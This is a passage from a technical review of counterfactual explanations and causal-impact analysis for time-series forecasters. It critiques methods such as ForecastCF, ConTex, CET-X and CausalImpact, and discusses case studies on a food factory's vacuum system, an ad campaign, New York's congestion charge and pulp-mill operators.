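Chukwu and colleagues recommend changing the input at one moment and modelling the effect on the rest of the series before running the predictor. This would prevent the inconsistency in the diabetes example, but it requires a reliable model of the patient, such as the simulator that Prendin and colleagues used to replay meals. Kinjo's smoothness measure, which is zero for a steady rise and high for a zigzag, is a simpler check. It would detect an isolated spike, but it would also penalize the steep morning rise in a normal day's electricity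 demand. *Navigating Time's Possibilities* (2026) instead searches among plausible future paths.

In *Why Did This Model Forecast This Future?*, Raman, Nonnemaker and colleagues (2023) use "counterfactual" for a different question. They study models that predict a probability for each possible future, and ask how the uncertainty would change if the model had observed a different real stretch of the past. When two pedestrians walk towards each other, for example, the forecast is uncertain until one of them steps aside, so that moment is important. The method does not edit the input or aim for a particular forecast. In *Probing the Robustness of Time-series Forecasting Models with CounterfacTS*, Kjærnli, Mas-Ribas and colleagues (2024) use the word for series whose trend or seasonal pattern a user alters by hand to see where a forecasting model performs badly.

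### Changes that exploit the forecaster

An adversarial example is an input with slight changes that a person would ignore but that make a model give a very different output. Searching for one is almost the same as searching for a counterfactual, since both mean finding a small change that produces a chosen output.

Suppose a forecaster multiplies each of 288 past hourly values by either +0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the results. Changing every value by 0.05 in the direction that raises the forecast would raise it by 0.72. The distance between the original and changed inputs would be only 0.85, and compactness would be 100%, because the ConTex tests count any change of up to 0.05 as no change. A counterfactual can therefore score well on all three measures without giving the user any information about electricity demand.

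Studies of classifiers suggest that this is a practical problem. Schlegel and Seidl found that unconstrained gradient methods could make tiny changes to more than 70% of a series, while evolutionary methods, which repeatedly modify and select candidate series, changed as little as 10%. Chukwu and colleagues added random noise to counterfactuals from four methods and found that the predictions were highly sensitive to it. Such counterfactuals are of little use as recommendations to patients, who may not follow them exactly.

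One remedy is to restrict where the search can make changes. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to mark the values that matter for a classifier's prediction, aiming for about a tenth of the series when generating counterfactuals. The method then penalizes both changes elsewhere and results that do not resemble real data. They report more stable counterfactuals than those from competing methods. However, a mistake in the importance scores carries over to the counterfactual. Even with correct scores, the restriction could rule out counterfactuals that change lower-ranked inputs, and Mothilal and colleagues found many of these.

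Filtering out strange-looking changes can also hide a weakness in the model. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) distinguishes plausible counterfactuals, which are consistent with the data, from faithful ones, which are consistent with what the model has learned. If a forecaster reacts to tiny ripples in its input, a counterfactual made of ripples is faithful. An engineer should see it, but an operator who wants advice should not. The paper proposes generating counterfactuals while training a classifier and teaching the classifier to make them plausible. This could make counterfactuals both plausible and faithful, but it does not help explain a model already in use.

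### Many answers to the same question

Several changes can usually bring a forecast into the same band. In the load example, lowering yesterday's load by 1 GW would bring the forecast to 7.5 GW, and so would raising the temperature by 2.5 degrees. An analyst can use a distance measure to choose between these changes, but the choice then depends on the units, as the earlier example showed.

Kinjo shows that there is exactly one best answer when the forecaster is linear and the distance is squared. For other forecasters, a heavier penalty on distance makes a single best answer more likely, but there is rarely such a guarantee for a neural network. The search settings can also affect the answer. In one of Kinjo's simulations with an LSTM, changing how much of each step the search carried over into the next changed the total objective by only 0.2% but increased the squared distance from the real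 input by 13%.

Voets and colleagues argue that a single trained network makes the changes more consistent from one series to the next. The network returns the same answer for the same series and target, but that answer is not necessarily the only one. When they trained ConTex five times with PatchTST on cash withdrawals, the share of unchanged values averaged 31%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Retraining the network could therefore noticeably change the explanation, even when the forecaster stays the same.

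Schlegel and Seidl favour showing several counterfactuals. Evolutionary methods naturally produce a set of candidates, each with a different balance of validity, distance and compactness. The user can then choose the one that makes most sense in practice. However, the search takes longer, and a busy operator has more to read.

### Targets that are easy to reach

The high validity scores from 2023 depend partly on the choice of target. Wang and colleagues tuned the width of the bands for each dataset. With one forecaster on the cash-withdrawal data, ForecastCF placed 99.5% of forecast steps in the band while leaving 98% of the input values unchanged, so most of those forecasts must already have been in the band or very close to it. Validity also depended on the target in their additional tests on banking data, where it rose when they widened the band or asked for a smaller change.

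A target close to the present level can still be sensible. Wang and colleagues suggest flat bands for keeping a quantity stable, and bands with fixed limits for preventing dangerously low blood pressure. However, a method's score on such targets is weak evidence of whether it could produce a large change.

Voets and colleagues therefore set their targets by a common rule. They used flat and rising bands at increasingly unusual levels of the forecaster's output, and chose the width so that existing series would have about half of their forecast steps in the band for the easiest flat target. The datasets still differed in difficulty. For that target, 49% of the M4 series already met the band at every step, compared with 29% of the electricity series. For the hardest rising target, the figures were 21% and zero. All the methods except ForecastCF reached a validity of at least 97% on M4, so those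 four cases barely distinguish them. Reporting how many forecasts were in the band before the search would show how much each method had added.

### Edits to a past that nobody can change

Wang and colleagues illustrate ForecastCF with a shop that has 14 days of sales data and wants sales to grow over the next 12. The counterfactual lowers sales in the first week and raises them in the second. Wang and colleagues interpret these edits as the effects of a price increase followed by a marketing campaign, and call the result actionable. But the 14 days are over when the shop receives the forecast. The edits also change recorded sales rather than price or advertising, so the shop would still have to work out what could have caused those changes. ConTex has the same limitation because it edits past values of the series it forecasts, although Voets and colleagues describe it as showing how to alter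 present conditions.

Chukwu and colleagues distinguish explanations from recommendations, which such claims conflate. An explanation describes how a model would have responded to a different past, whether or not anyone could have changed that past. A recommendation has to specify something a person can do now, and it assumes that an action that would have worked before will work again. ForecastCF and ConTex can provide explanations but not recommendations.

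Kinjo's method is designed to investigate past causes, and it changes only covariates. Extending it to future decisions is difficult because future covariates have no recorded values from which to measure distance. Kinjo suggests starting from the latest value, a recent average or a separate forecast of each covariate, so that the search could propose settings that somebody can still choose.

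## Choosing future settings for a food factory's vacuum system

Gianlucca Zuin and Adriano Veloso worked with M. Dias Branco, a food company with a third of Brazil's biscuit and pasta market, to develop a method for choosing future settings for a factory's vacuum system. In *Navigating Time's Possibilities*, they start from a desired future pressure in the system and search for future paths of the other process variables that would lead to it. ForecastCF and the ConTex method of Voets and colleagues edit past values instead. Zuin and Veloso deposited their code and data in 2024, and a preprint appeared in March 2026.

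The factory controls food odours with a deodorizer, which needs a steady vacuum. If the pressure rises too far, an event called a vacuum break, odours can contaminate the food. A closed circuit carries heat from the vacuum equipment to a heat exchanger, where water from a cooling tower removes it. Sensors record 33 variables every three seconds, and the search covers the next ten readings, or 30 seconds.

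### A range of futures for every input

To keep the paths realistic, Zuin and Veloso trained models to forecast quantiles. The 0.9 quantile of a future reading is the value the reading should fall below 90% of the time. A model learns it by minimizing the pinball loss. For the 0.9 quantile, a forecast one unit too low adds 0.9 to the loss, while one that is one unit too high adds only 0.1, so training pushes the forecast up until about 90% of readings fall below it. For one process variable, the models gave a plausible range of 1.84 to 1.98 for the reading 15 seconds ahead.

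A candidate future is a list of quantiles, one for each variable at each step, with up to 330 numbers in all. If the list gives 0.9 for a water temperature at the first step, the method treats the 0.9 quantile as if a sensor had recorded it and forecasts the second step from there. A separate model then forecasts the pressure from the completed paths.

A path can be implausible even when each of its steps is plausible. If the quantiles are accurate, one reading has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding its 0.9 quantile, but the chance that ten consecutive readings all do so is one in ten billion. The search therefore also needs a penalty for unlikely paths.

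For a variable that people control, a quantile forecast describes what operators usually do. If nobody has ever opened a valve fully, the method will treat a fully open valve as implausible, even if an operator could easily open it that far. This keeps the search away from settings absent from the forecaster's training data, but it may also exclude an unusual action needed in an emergency.

### Granger causality

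The forecast for each variable could draw on the past of all the others. Zuin and Veloso narrowed the choice with Granger causality tests. A series x Granger-causes a series y if the past of x improves the forecast of y beyond what y's own past provides. The test fits the equation

yₜ = a + b₁yₜ₋₁ + … + bₚyₜ₋ₚ + c₁xₜ₋₁ + … + cₚxₜ₋ₚ

with and without the x terms, then checks whether the x terms improve the forecast by more than chance would explain. Zuin and Veloso tested every pair of variables and accepted a link if the p-value was below 0.05.

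The 33 variables form 1,056 ordered pairs, so about 53 would pass at that threshold even if no variable helped to predict any other. The paper describes no correction for this. Each test also used only two variables, whereas the full definition that Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) give in *One Thing Leads to Another* requires the improvement in prediction to persist after the analyst accounts for every other available series. Adding variables can reverse a result, as Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013) note in *Clive Granger*, a memoir of the economist who introduced the test in 1969.

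Predictive value is a sensible criterion for choosing a forecaster's inputs, but the Granger test cannot support Zuin and Veloso's description of the links as causal. The economist Kevin Hoover writes in Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger* that Granger causality concerns "predictability and not control". For instance, the money supply Granger-causes national income in American data, but this does not show that the Federal Reserve can use it to steer the economy. In the glucose records, insulin doses would probably pass a pairwise test as a Granger cause of rising glucose, because people take insulin with food.

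The best predictor can even be a variable with no effect at all. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) gives an example with three variables, in which each N is random noise:

X₁ = N₁, Y = X₁ + N_Y, X₂ = 10Y + N₂

If the noise terms have the same spread, X₂/10 predicts Y with a tenth of the error of X₁. But changing X₂ directly doesn't affect Y, whereas changing X₁ changes Y by the same amount. In a factory, X₁ could be a valve setting that controls the pressure Y, and X₂ a gauge reading that responds to it.

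### The genetic search

The pressure forecaster is a LightGBM model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Its forecast stays constant under most tiny changes to the input and then jumps, so a gradient search like ForecastCF's would have no slope to follow. Zuin and Veloso instead used a genetic algorithm that starts with 200 candidate futures. To choose each parent, it draws three candidates at random and takes the best. It combines parts of two parents, alters some quantiles at random, and adds some new candidates to keep the population varied. It repeats this for up to 100 generations.

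The algorithm tries to minimise three quantities:

- the distance between the forecast pressure and the desired pressure
- the difference between the new path X′ and the observed one X, measured as 1 − (X · X′) / (‖X‖ ‖X′‖)
- the improbability of the new path, measured as −log P(X′ | observed data)

The paper does not say how the algorithm trades these objectives against one another, although the choice of path depends on it.

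The second objective is an odd measure of change because it compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their size. Doubling every reading would count as no change. Unless the analyst rescales the variables, changes in those with small values also barely affect the result. If two readings go from 100 and 1 to 100 and 2, the second has doubled, but the measured difference is only 0.00005.

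### Two tests of the forecaster

Zuin and Veloso tested the pressure forecasts in two ways. In the first, they trained each model on one month and tested it on the next. In the second, which covered the last 10,000 readings, they used the data up to the latest point to forecast what followed. The table gives each model's R², which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than predicting the average.

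| Test | Model | R² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next month | LightGBM | 0.505 | 2.210 |
| Next month | Linear regression | 0.401 | 2.375 |
| Next month | LSTM | 0.074 | 3.432 |
| Latest readings | LightGBM | 0.916 | 1.602 |
| Latest readings | ARIMA | 0.914 | 1.557 |

LightGBM's R² rose from 0.505 in the monthly test to 0.916 on the latest readings, but this exaggerates the improvement, because its mean squared error fell by only 28%. R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the pressure, so higher variance raises R² even if the error stays the same. The variance implied by these figures was roughly 4.5 in the monthly test and 19 in the latest readings.

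Some of the figures also conflict. ARIMA has both the lower mean squared error and the lower R², which is impossible if the models were scored on the same stretch of data. The paper gives the length of that stretch as 83 hours, but 10,000 readings taken three seconds apart span about 8.3 hours.

ARIMA's result raises a more serious doubt about the counterfactuals. ARIMA usually forecasts a series only from its own past values. If it nearly matches LightGBM, the other 32 variables added little accuracy in this test, so the high R² is weak evidence that LightGBM learned how those variables affect the pressure. The counterfactual search depends on those effects because it changes the other variables to reach its target.

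The forecasters were also weakest at the extremes, underestimating unusually high pressures, especially when the training month contained few of them. More examples of peaks helped, but the forecasts are still least reliable during vacuum breaks, which are extreme by definition and are when operators most need advice.

### What the search found

In the published example, the pressure was unusually high and heading for a vacuum break. Zuin and Veloso set a target of 5.0 pascals (Pa) for the future pressure. The search returned a path with a forecast of 5.87 Pa, which they accepted because it lay between 4 and 6 Pa. They also describe a tolerance of 5%, which the example would have failed because 5.87 Pa is 17% above the target.

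The projected pressure was only 0.13 Pa below the upper limit, while the forecaster's root mean square error was about 1.5 Pa, if the monthly errors are in pascals, as the target is. The real pressure could therefore easily have ended above the limit even if every variable had followed the suggested path.

Zuin and Veloso gave the path a likelihood of 42.9%, which is better understood as a score for how ordinary the path is than as the chance that it will happen. They calculated it from how far the quantiles of the controllable variables lay from 0.5. By comparison, even one variable has only about a 0.1% chance of staying in the middle half of its expected range for ten steps, if the steps are independent.

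Zuin and Veloso repeated the whole procedure 30 times, and 28 runs found an acceptable path. This shows that the search can usually find a path whose forecast meets the target. It would be more informative to know how often the most likely path, with every quantile at 0.5, already met the target. The study didn't compare the search with another method either, because Zuin and Veloso found no strong baseline in the literature.

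They report that the company's experts tried many scenarios "with great enthusiasm", learned new patterns and developed countermeasures against vacuum breaks. But they describe no case in which an operator followed a suggested path, and they give no count of vacuum breaks before and after. They also do not report how long a search takes, and a 30-second horizon would leave very little time to run one, choose among its answers and act. Preparing responses in advance seems a more realistic use.

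### Choosing the variables before the search

Zuin and Veloso check which variables somebody can control only after the search, when specialists look through the population for a future they could bring about. CET-X, the method from Kinjo, settles this first. The user names the covariates that the search may change, such as advertising, and all the others, such as the weather, keep their recorded values. The search then minimises

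Σ wₜ (x̄ₜ − x̂ₜ)² + λ Σ δₖₜ (z̃ₖₜ − zₖₜ)²

This adds to the usual counterfactual objective a weight wₜ on the gap between the target x̄ₜ and the forecast x̂ₜ at each step, and a penalty δₖₜ for moving covariate k from its recorded value zₖₜ to z̃ₖₜ. Each forecast feeds into the next, so an early change can affect every later step.

CET-X changes only the last q steps. Kinjo's reasons are that forecast errors build up and the search grows harder over longer periods, and that a manager can do more with advice about the last three months than about the last ten years.

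With a linear forecaster, the distance penalty makes the answer unique. Suppose the forecast rises by 0.2 for each unit of one covariate and 0.5 for each unit of another. Raising the forecast by 1 takes five units of the first, two of the second, or any of infinitely many combinations. Penalizing squared distance makes the objective bowl-shaped, with one lowest point. With equal weights on the two changes and a very small λ, that point is 0.69 units of the first covariate and 1.72 of the second, the same sizes of change as in the load example.

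A non-linear forecaster can add more low points. In one of Kinjo's simulations, two covariates acted mainly through their squares, so raising one from zero had almost the same effect as lowering it. Over 195 windows, the suggested changes to the latest value of the stronger covariate ranged from −1.43 to +1.43 and averaged close to zero. A larger λ can restore a single answer but may leave the forecast far from the target.

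Kinjo's most direct test of CET-X used 200 artificial data points from a linear process in which the two covariates had effects of 0.2 and 0.5, so a formula could give the exact answer. When the objective weighted several steps equally, the search came within about 0.06 of the exact covariate values on average. When only the last step counted, the gap was 0.21, and the forecast missed the target of 2 by about 0.46 because of the penalty. Across the whole series, the average change to the stronger covariate's latest value was 2.4 times the change to the weaker one's, close to the true ratio of 2.5.

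Acting on the forecast was unusually safe in this simulation. Kinjo drew the two covariates independently at random and built their effects into the process, so nothing else could explain why they predicted the outcome.

The experiment on Google searches for sake had no such protection. The method suggested a steady rise in searches for Japanese cuisine, and Kinjo concludes from this that promoting the cuisine over the long term would increase sake sales. But the data included neither sales nor promotions. Searches for sake and hot pot also follow similar seasons, so cold weather could drive both, and serving hot pot in July might not increase a restaurant's sake sales. The suggested changes also varied widely between windows. For cuisine searches four months back, they ranged from a fall of 3.3 standard deviations to a rise of 4.6.

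### From a forecast to an instruction

Changing a setting based on a correct forecasting model can still give bad results, because changing one input may change others. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) proved that acting only on the inputs a counterfactual changes will, in general, reliably produce the predicted result only if those inputs affect no others. In their example, a farming team moves its rice paddy uphill because a model forecasts a better yield there. The air also cools by about 1 °C for every 100 metres of height, which could cancel the gain.

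Ignoring such effects can also make advice too demanding. In another of their examples, a bank approves a loan if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls $25,000 short, so a counterfactual might raise the salary to $100,000. But if the applicant saves 30% of any extra salary, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because the raise also adds $3,000 to savings.

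CET-X is exposed to this problem because it fixes every covariate it does not change. The factory method allows for some knock-on effects, since a changed reading feeds into later forecasts of the variables linked to it. However, its search also picks a favorable quantile for each of those variables. Suppose a path lowers the pressure by 2 Pa, with 0.5 Pa coming from opening a valve and 1.5 Pa from cooler tower water. Operators who open the valve can count on only the 0.5 Pa. A safer search would choose quantiles only for the controllable variables and require the path to work across a range of values for the others.

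Records from a controlled plant can mislead a forecaster in the same way as records from an insulin pump. If operators open a valve whenever the pressure rises, the forecaster may associate an open valve with high pressure, and the search would recommend closing the valve to lower the pressure.

Engineers could test for this by moving one setting in small steps at random times during normal operation, then comparing the change in pressure with the change the model forecasts. If they had already changed a setting without such a trial, they would need to estimate how the pressure would have behaved without the change, which is a task for causal-impact analysis.

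## Causal-impact analysis of an advertising campaign

In causal-impact analysis, an analyst trains a forecaster on the period before an event, such as the start of an advertising campaign. The analyst then forecasts the period after the event as if it had not happened and subtracts the forecast from the recorded values. For example, if the forecast for a website is 100, 110 and 120 visits over three days and the site receives 112, 125 and 130, the daily effects are 12, 15 and 10, for a total of 37 visits.

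The estimated effect is the observed value minus the forecast, so it includes any forecast error. To reduce that error, analysts often add control series that move with the target but are not affected by the campaign, such as visits from regions where it did not run. The forecasting model also uses control values recorded after the campaign began, so it can account for a general rise in demand that the target's own past could not reveal. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues developed a widely used version of this approach at Google, described in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models* (2015). They tested it on a real campaign and released it as software called CausalImpact.

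### A forecast made of separate parts

Their forecaster is a Bayesian structural time-series model, which adds up several components:

yₜ = μₜ + γₜ + β₁x₁ₜ + … + βⱼxⱼₜ + noise

Here μₜ is the current level of the series, γₜ is a seasonal effect such as the day of the week, and each x is a control series with its own coefficient β. The level changes from one day to the next:

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + δₜ + random step

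The slope δₜ is the current trend and follows its own random walk. The seasonal effects sum to about zero over a full cycle, so they describe a repeating pattern without changing the level.

When there are many candidate control series, some will match the target's history by chance. The model therefore gives each coefficient a prior probability of being exactly zero, which would exclude that series. If an analyst has ten candidates and expects three to be useful, each starts with a 30% chance of inclusion. The data then raise or lower these chances, and the forecast averages over many combinations of controls.

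The campaign analysis simulates 10,000 futures, each with slightly different coefficients and random steps. Subtracting each future from the recorded values gives 10,000 estimates of the effect, and the middle 95% of them form the interval.

The forecast becomes more uncertain each day because the random steps in the level add up. Suppose that in the three-day example the only uncertainty comes from a daily step with a standard deviation of 5 visits. The forecast's standard deviation is then 5 visits on the first day, 7.1 on the second and 8.7 on the third. An unexpected step on the first day also shifts the other two days, so the daily errors tend to have the same sign and add up in the total. The standard deviation of the total is 18.7 visits, and the 95% interval around the effect of 37 runs from just above 0 to 74. Treating the three daily errors as independent would give an interval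 of 13 to 61, which is too narrow. The software avoids this mistake by adding up the effect along each simulated future.

Good control series slow this widening because they leave less variation for the random steps to explain. For the campaign, Brodersen and colleagues relied heavily on the controls to capture the trend and seasonal pattern. Their model combined a level, without a slope or seasonal component, with controls that had fixed coefficients.

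### The estimate and the experiment

One of Google's advertisers in the United States ran product ads beside search results for six weeks. The ads appeared in 95 of 190 regions, one chosen at random from each pair with similar offline sales. Brodersen and colleagues counted all visits to the advertiser's site from Google's results page, because some people who clicked an ad would otherwise have clicked the ordinary link. They combined the 95 regions into one series, as if the campaign had run in a single place.

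They then compared their results with an earlier analysis of the randomised experiment. They also repeated the forecast, replacing the untreated regions as controls with Google Trends data on searches related to the advertiser's industry.

| Analysis | Control series | Extra clicks | Increase (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | untreated regions | 84,700 | 19% to 22% |
| Causal impact, treated regions | untreated regions | 88,400 | 22% (13% to 30%) |
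| Causal impact, treated regions | related searches | 85,900 | 21% (12% to 30%) |
| Causal impact, untreated regions | related searches | not given | 2% (−6% to 10%) |

The estimate of 85,900 is the most impressive because it was made without the experiment's control regions and still came within about 2% of the experimental result. The analysis of the untreated regions also found no clear effect, as expected.

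Brodersen and colleagues conclude that their approach "effectively obviated the need for the original randomised experiment". One campaign cannot support such a general claim. The interval with related searches is 18 percentage points wide, which implies a typical error of about a fifth of the effect, while the experiment's interval is three points wide. The close match between the two estimates was therefore probably partly luck. The related searches also failed to predict a spike in visits that appeared in both treated and untreated regions two weeks before the campaign. If such a spike had occurred during the campaign, the analysis would have attributed it to the ads.

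The random choice of regions also helped, because an advertiser who chooses freely may advertise where it already expects sales to rise, and the forecast would miss that rise. Brodersen and colleagues say their approach avoids this problem when the choice of market is random.

The method can also miss small effects. In simulations with six months of data after the event, it missed a 1% increase about nine times in ten, although it detected a 25% increase in most cases. An interval that includes zero is therefore poor evidence that a campaign had no effect.

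### Controls that the event also changed

In the three-day example, suppose the campaign also raises visits in the control regions, perhaps because people there see the ads while travelling. If this makes the forecast 10% too high, it becomes 110, 121 and 132. The estimated daily effects become 2, 4 and −2, and the total falls from 37 to 4, although the campaign still brought in 37 visits. Conversely, if a shop's promotion draws customers away from other branches, using those branches as controls will lower the forecast and exaggerate the promotion's effect.

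The controls most similar to the treated area are often the most exposed to the intervention. Analysts commonly choose neighbouring areas because they resemble the treated one, but *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025) warns that policies often affect neighbours as well. Brodersen and colleagues argue that a single advertiser is unlikely to change search volume for a whole industry. That is reasonable for a small company but less so for a dominant brand.

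*Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (2024) proposes forecasting each candidate control from data before the event and checking whether its later values depart from the forecast. A departure could mean that the event affected the control or that general conditions changed. If demand rose everywhere, removing every control that departed from its forecast would discard the controls that rose with demand, which are the ones the analyst needs.

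### A congestion charge without control series

When an event affects a whole city, there may be no unaffected series to use as a control. In January 2025, New York began charging most cars $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street. In *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) decided against control series because the charge could change travel throughout the city. They used TimesFM 2.0, a time-series foundation model from Google, to forecast travel for each bus route, subway station and census tract from its own past data.

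They held back some data from before the charge to correct these forecasts. For each route or station, they removed the average forecast error, then adjusted the intervals to contain about 90% of the held-back values. They used the corrected forecasts as estimates of travel without the charge and compared them with recorded travel up to the end of April 2025.

By this measure, the charge raised subway use by 6.0%, or 23.0 million rides, and bus use by 6.4%, or 7.7 million rides. Trips of all kinds fell by about 2.1 million across the city and by nearly 10% within the charging zone. Li, Zhuang and colleagues infer that more people switched modes of transport than stopped travelling, but caution that the ridership and trip data are not directly comparable. The transit agency had reported growth of about 7% for the subway and 12% for buses. Under the model, part of that growth, especially on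 buses, came from trends that would have continued without the charge.

The bus estimate is harder to interpret than the subway estimate because bus use rose by 11.2% inside the zone and 8.0% outside it, both more than the 6.4% rise for the whole city. Routes that cross the boundary or a different averaging method could explain this.

Omitting control series avoids bias from controls that the intervention affected, but it makes the estimate more vulnerable to other events. If many employers had called staff back to the office in January 2025, the forecast would have missed the extra journeys, and the estimated effect of the charge would have included them. Li, Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such shocks. Accurate forecasts for 2024 would not rule them out either, because the shock would have come later.

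### Simultaneous events and changing relations

A careful choice of dates can keep some other events out of the analysis. In *Let Time Tell*, Cho (2026) studied the US Supreme Court's *Heller* ruling of June 2008, which struck down the handgun ban in Washington, D.C. Cho forecast monthly background checks, a proxy for gun purchases, with a Gaussian process, a machine-learning method whose intervals widen where curves that fit the past equally well diverge in the future. Cho ended the analysis in October because Barack Obama's election in November might have led people to buy guns before any new restrictions.

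Over the four months, Washington had 15.1 more checks per 100,000 people than forecast, with a 95% interval of 13.0 to 17.3. That is only about 90 checks, but the ban had kept the earlier numbers near zero. No such ban had ended in the other 49 jurisdictions in the study, and their estimates clustered around zero. Anticipation of the election is therefore an unlikely explanation, since it should have raised purchases there too.

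Cho also ran placebo checks, setting the event at earlier dates and testing for an effect where there should be none. A standard regression that extends a fixed trend found false effects in 58% to 67% of the months tested, while the Gaussian process found none. Such checks can expose a bad forecasting model, but they cannot show that conditions stayed the same after the real event. In Cho's simulations, CausalImpact's 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time when the pre-event record was of intermediate length.

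The relation between the target and its controls can also change. For example, if a competitor opens in the control regions during a campaign, visits there will no longer track visits in the treated regions. Brodersen and colleagues simulated a sudden change by tripling the random drift in part of their artificial data 90 days into a campaign, and the estimates quickly became much less accurate. Their model can let coefficients drift gradually, but it estimates the usual amount of drift from the period before the event, so it cannot predict a sudden change that comes later.

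### Switching the campaign off inside the model

The words "causal" and "counterfactual" also appear in work on how forecasters behave, which answers different questions. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, looks for biases in the forecasters themselves. *CEPAE* (2026) separates counterfactuals that estimate an event's effect from those that explain a model. An advertiser could ask any of these questions:

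| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| What did the campaign change? | Recorded visits against a forecast of visits without the campaign |
| How much does the campaign input change the forecast? | The forecast with the input switched on against the forecast with it switched off |
| What input would produce the forecast I want? | The real input against a nearby input that reaches the target |

ForecastCF and ConTex address the last question. To answer the question about the campaign input, an analyst gives the forecaster an input that is 1 during campaigns and 0 at other times, then runs the forecaster once with the input set to 1 and once with it set to 0. TimeGPT, a commercial forecaster, has a similar tool called "intervention", which replaces an input with its typical historical value. Nixtla's documentation, *Understanding forecasts*, presents the result as the forecast's sensitivity and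 advises users to do their normal testing before a major business change.

That advice is sound because the model's response can differ greatly from the campaign's effect. Suppose a toy shop advertises every December, when sales are 30% higher anyway, and the ads do nothing. A forecasting model with a campaign input but no calendar input could learn to associate campaigns with 30% higher sales. Its December forecasts would be accurate as long as the shop kept advertising in December. Switching the campaign input off would lower the forecast by nearly a quarter, which accurately reflects how the model works, but cancelling the ads would leave sales unchanged.

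In *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, Bai (2026) found this disagreement in four foundation models, using artificial series in which an input had no effect on the outcome but a hidden factor moved both. For each unit added to the input, Chronos-2 raised its forecast by 0.47, and TimesFM-2.5, combined with a regression on the input, by 0.72. When the earlier values of the input were random, all four models correctly gave 0.00. Ordinary regression had a similar error (0.42) with the hidden factor present, as the linear glucose formula did with basal insulin.

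Giving the models the hidden factor, including its future values, removed about two thirds of Chronos-2's false effect but almost none of TabPFN-TS's, though in Bai's main tests ordinary regression found the correct effect with the same information. Bai also retrained Chronos-2 on artificial series with randomised inputs. One version more than halved the overall distortion and lost only about 1% to 3% of its forecasting accuracy, but it still estimated an effect of 0.41 where the true effect was zero.

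### Accurate sales forecasts with the wrong response to price

Real sales records also show that a model can forecast accurately yet respond implausibly to a price change. Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, raised the price input by 10% and checked whether each model forecast lower sales. For snack crackers, Chronos-2 had the lowest forecast error but predicted unchanged or higher sales in 17% of cases. Double machine learning, an econometric method, had higher forecast error but predicted lower sales every time. The test checks only the direction of the response, because nobody knows what sales would have been at the higher price.

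Hong and colleagues therefore also used simulated sales, for which they knew the true effect. When shops cut prices more deeply in periods of high demand, more data generally improved the forecasts but not the predicted effect of price, because the extra records came from the same pricing habits. Choosing a model by forecast accuracy could even make the predicted effect less accurate. When they added variables that affect sales only through price as ordinary inputs, TabPFN's forecasts improved, but its error on the effect of a price change roughly doubled.

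*Training and Evaluating Causal Forecasting Models for Time-Series* (2024) reports a similar trade-off for train tickets. Ordinary models forecast demand best under the usual pricing, but around actual price changes, the best model designed for causal questions had 37% lower error than the best ordinary one.

### An event with no precedent

A forecaster can learn the effect of a campaign input only if its data contain campaigns. In *WhatIf-Bench*, Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested forecasters on simulated data centres, power grids, roads and water networks, where they knew how each input affected the outcome. When a future event repeated past input values, the models' errors were 48% to 85% lower than those of a naive forecast. When the inputs went beyond their past range, the improvement was at most 50%, and linear regression did 7% worse than the naive forecast. *CovNovBench* (2026)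 found that six foundation models often did little better than chance at predicting the direction of change for new kinds of intervention.

Causal-impact analysis can handle an unprecedented event because the forecasting model does not need the event as an input. Li, Zhuang and colleagues did not give TimesFM the congestion charge as an input, so Bai's finding about how the model responds to inputs does not undermine their estimate. However, the analysis is only possible after the event, so an advertiser deciding whether to run a campaign has to rely on an experiment, evidence from earlier campaigns or the model's response to the campaign input.

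Someone who has already run a campaign can use it to check how a forecasting model responds to its campaign input. If causal-impact analysis with unaffected regions as controls estimates an increase of 5%, but switching on the campaign input raises the forecast by 30%, the model is unsafe for planning the next campaign.

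## Pulp-mill operators using both kinds of explanation

Experts at the food factory were enthusiastic about the search for future settings, but Zuin and Veloso did not describe how the experts used it. Zhang, Methnani and colleagues began *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* (2025) by watching operators at work in two Swedish pulp and paper plants. They then built a display that combined importance scores with counterfactuals and tested it with five operators.

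A pulp mill cooks wood to remove lignin, the substance that binds the fibres together. The kappa number measures how much lignin is left, and operators usually aim for about 30. They also have to keep the process stable and produce only as much pulp as the rest of the plant can handle. When the kappa number drifts, they need to know whether it will leave the acceptable range and what to adjust if it does.

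### How operators already look for a cause

The researchers interviewed and observed ten operators during their shifts in 2022 and 2023. Most knew nothing about how machine-learning models work. When something went wrong, the operators plotted related sensors on one graph and looked back up to eight hours for an obvious deviation. If they found none, they searched weeks, months or even a year back for a time when the same sensors had behaved similarly, and checked what had worked then.

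Zhang and colleagues used real past cases as their counterfactuals because each comes with a record of what the operators did and what happened next. An edited history of the kind ForecastCF produces has no such record, since nobody ran the plant that way, so it would not fit this routine well.

### Five past cases instead of an edited input

The prototype used a Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), a neural forecasting model, trained on records from a digester, the vessel in which the wood cooks. The display showed the kappa forecast and a green target zone from 27 to 32, a simplified version of ForecastCF's bands. Inside the zone, it drew five past cases that resembled the current one but had kappa values in the target range. A bar chart ranked the sensors by importance, with two bars for each sensor, one for the current forecast and one for the past case the operator selected. Operators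 could also plot current and past sensor readings together.

The search through past records comes from CoMTE, a method for explaining classifiers that Ates, Aksar and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (2020). Suppose a classifier labels a computer's record faulty, and an engineer asks what would change the label to healthy. CoMTE finds a similar record in the training data that the classifier correctly labels healthy. It then copies whole series from the healthy record into the faulty one, each time choosing the series that most raises the probability of "healthy", until that probability reaches 95%. The copied series are the explanation. The search always has a solution, because copying every series would reproduce the healthy record.

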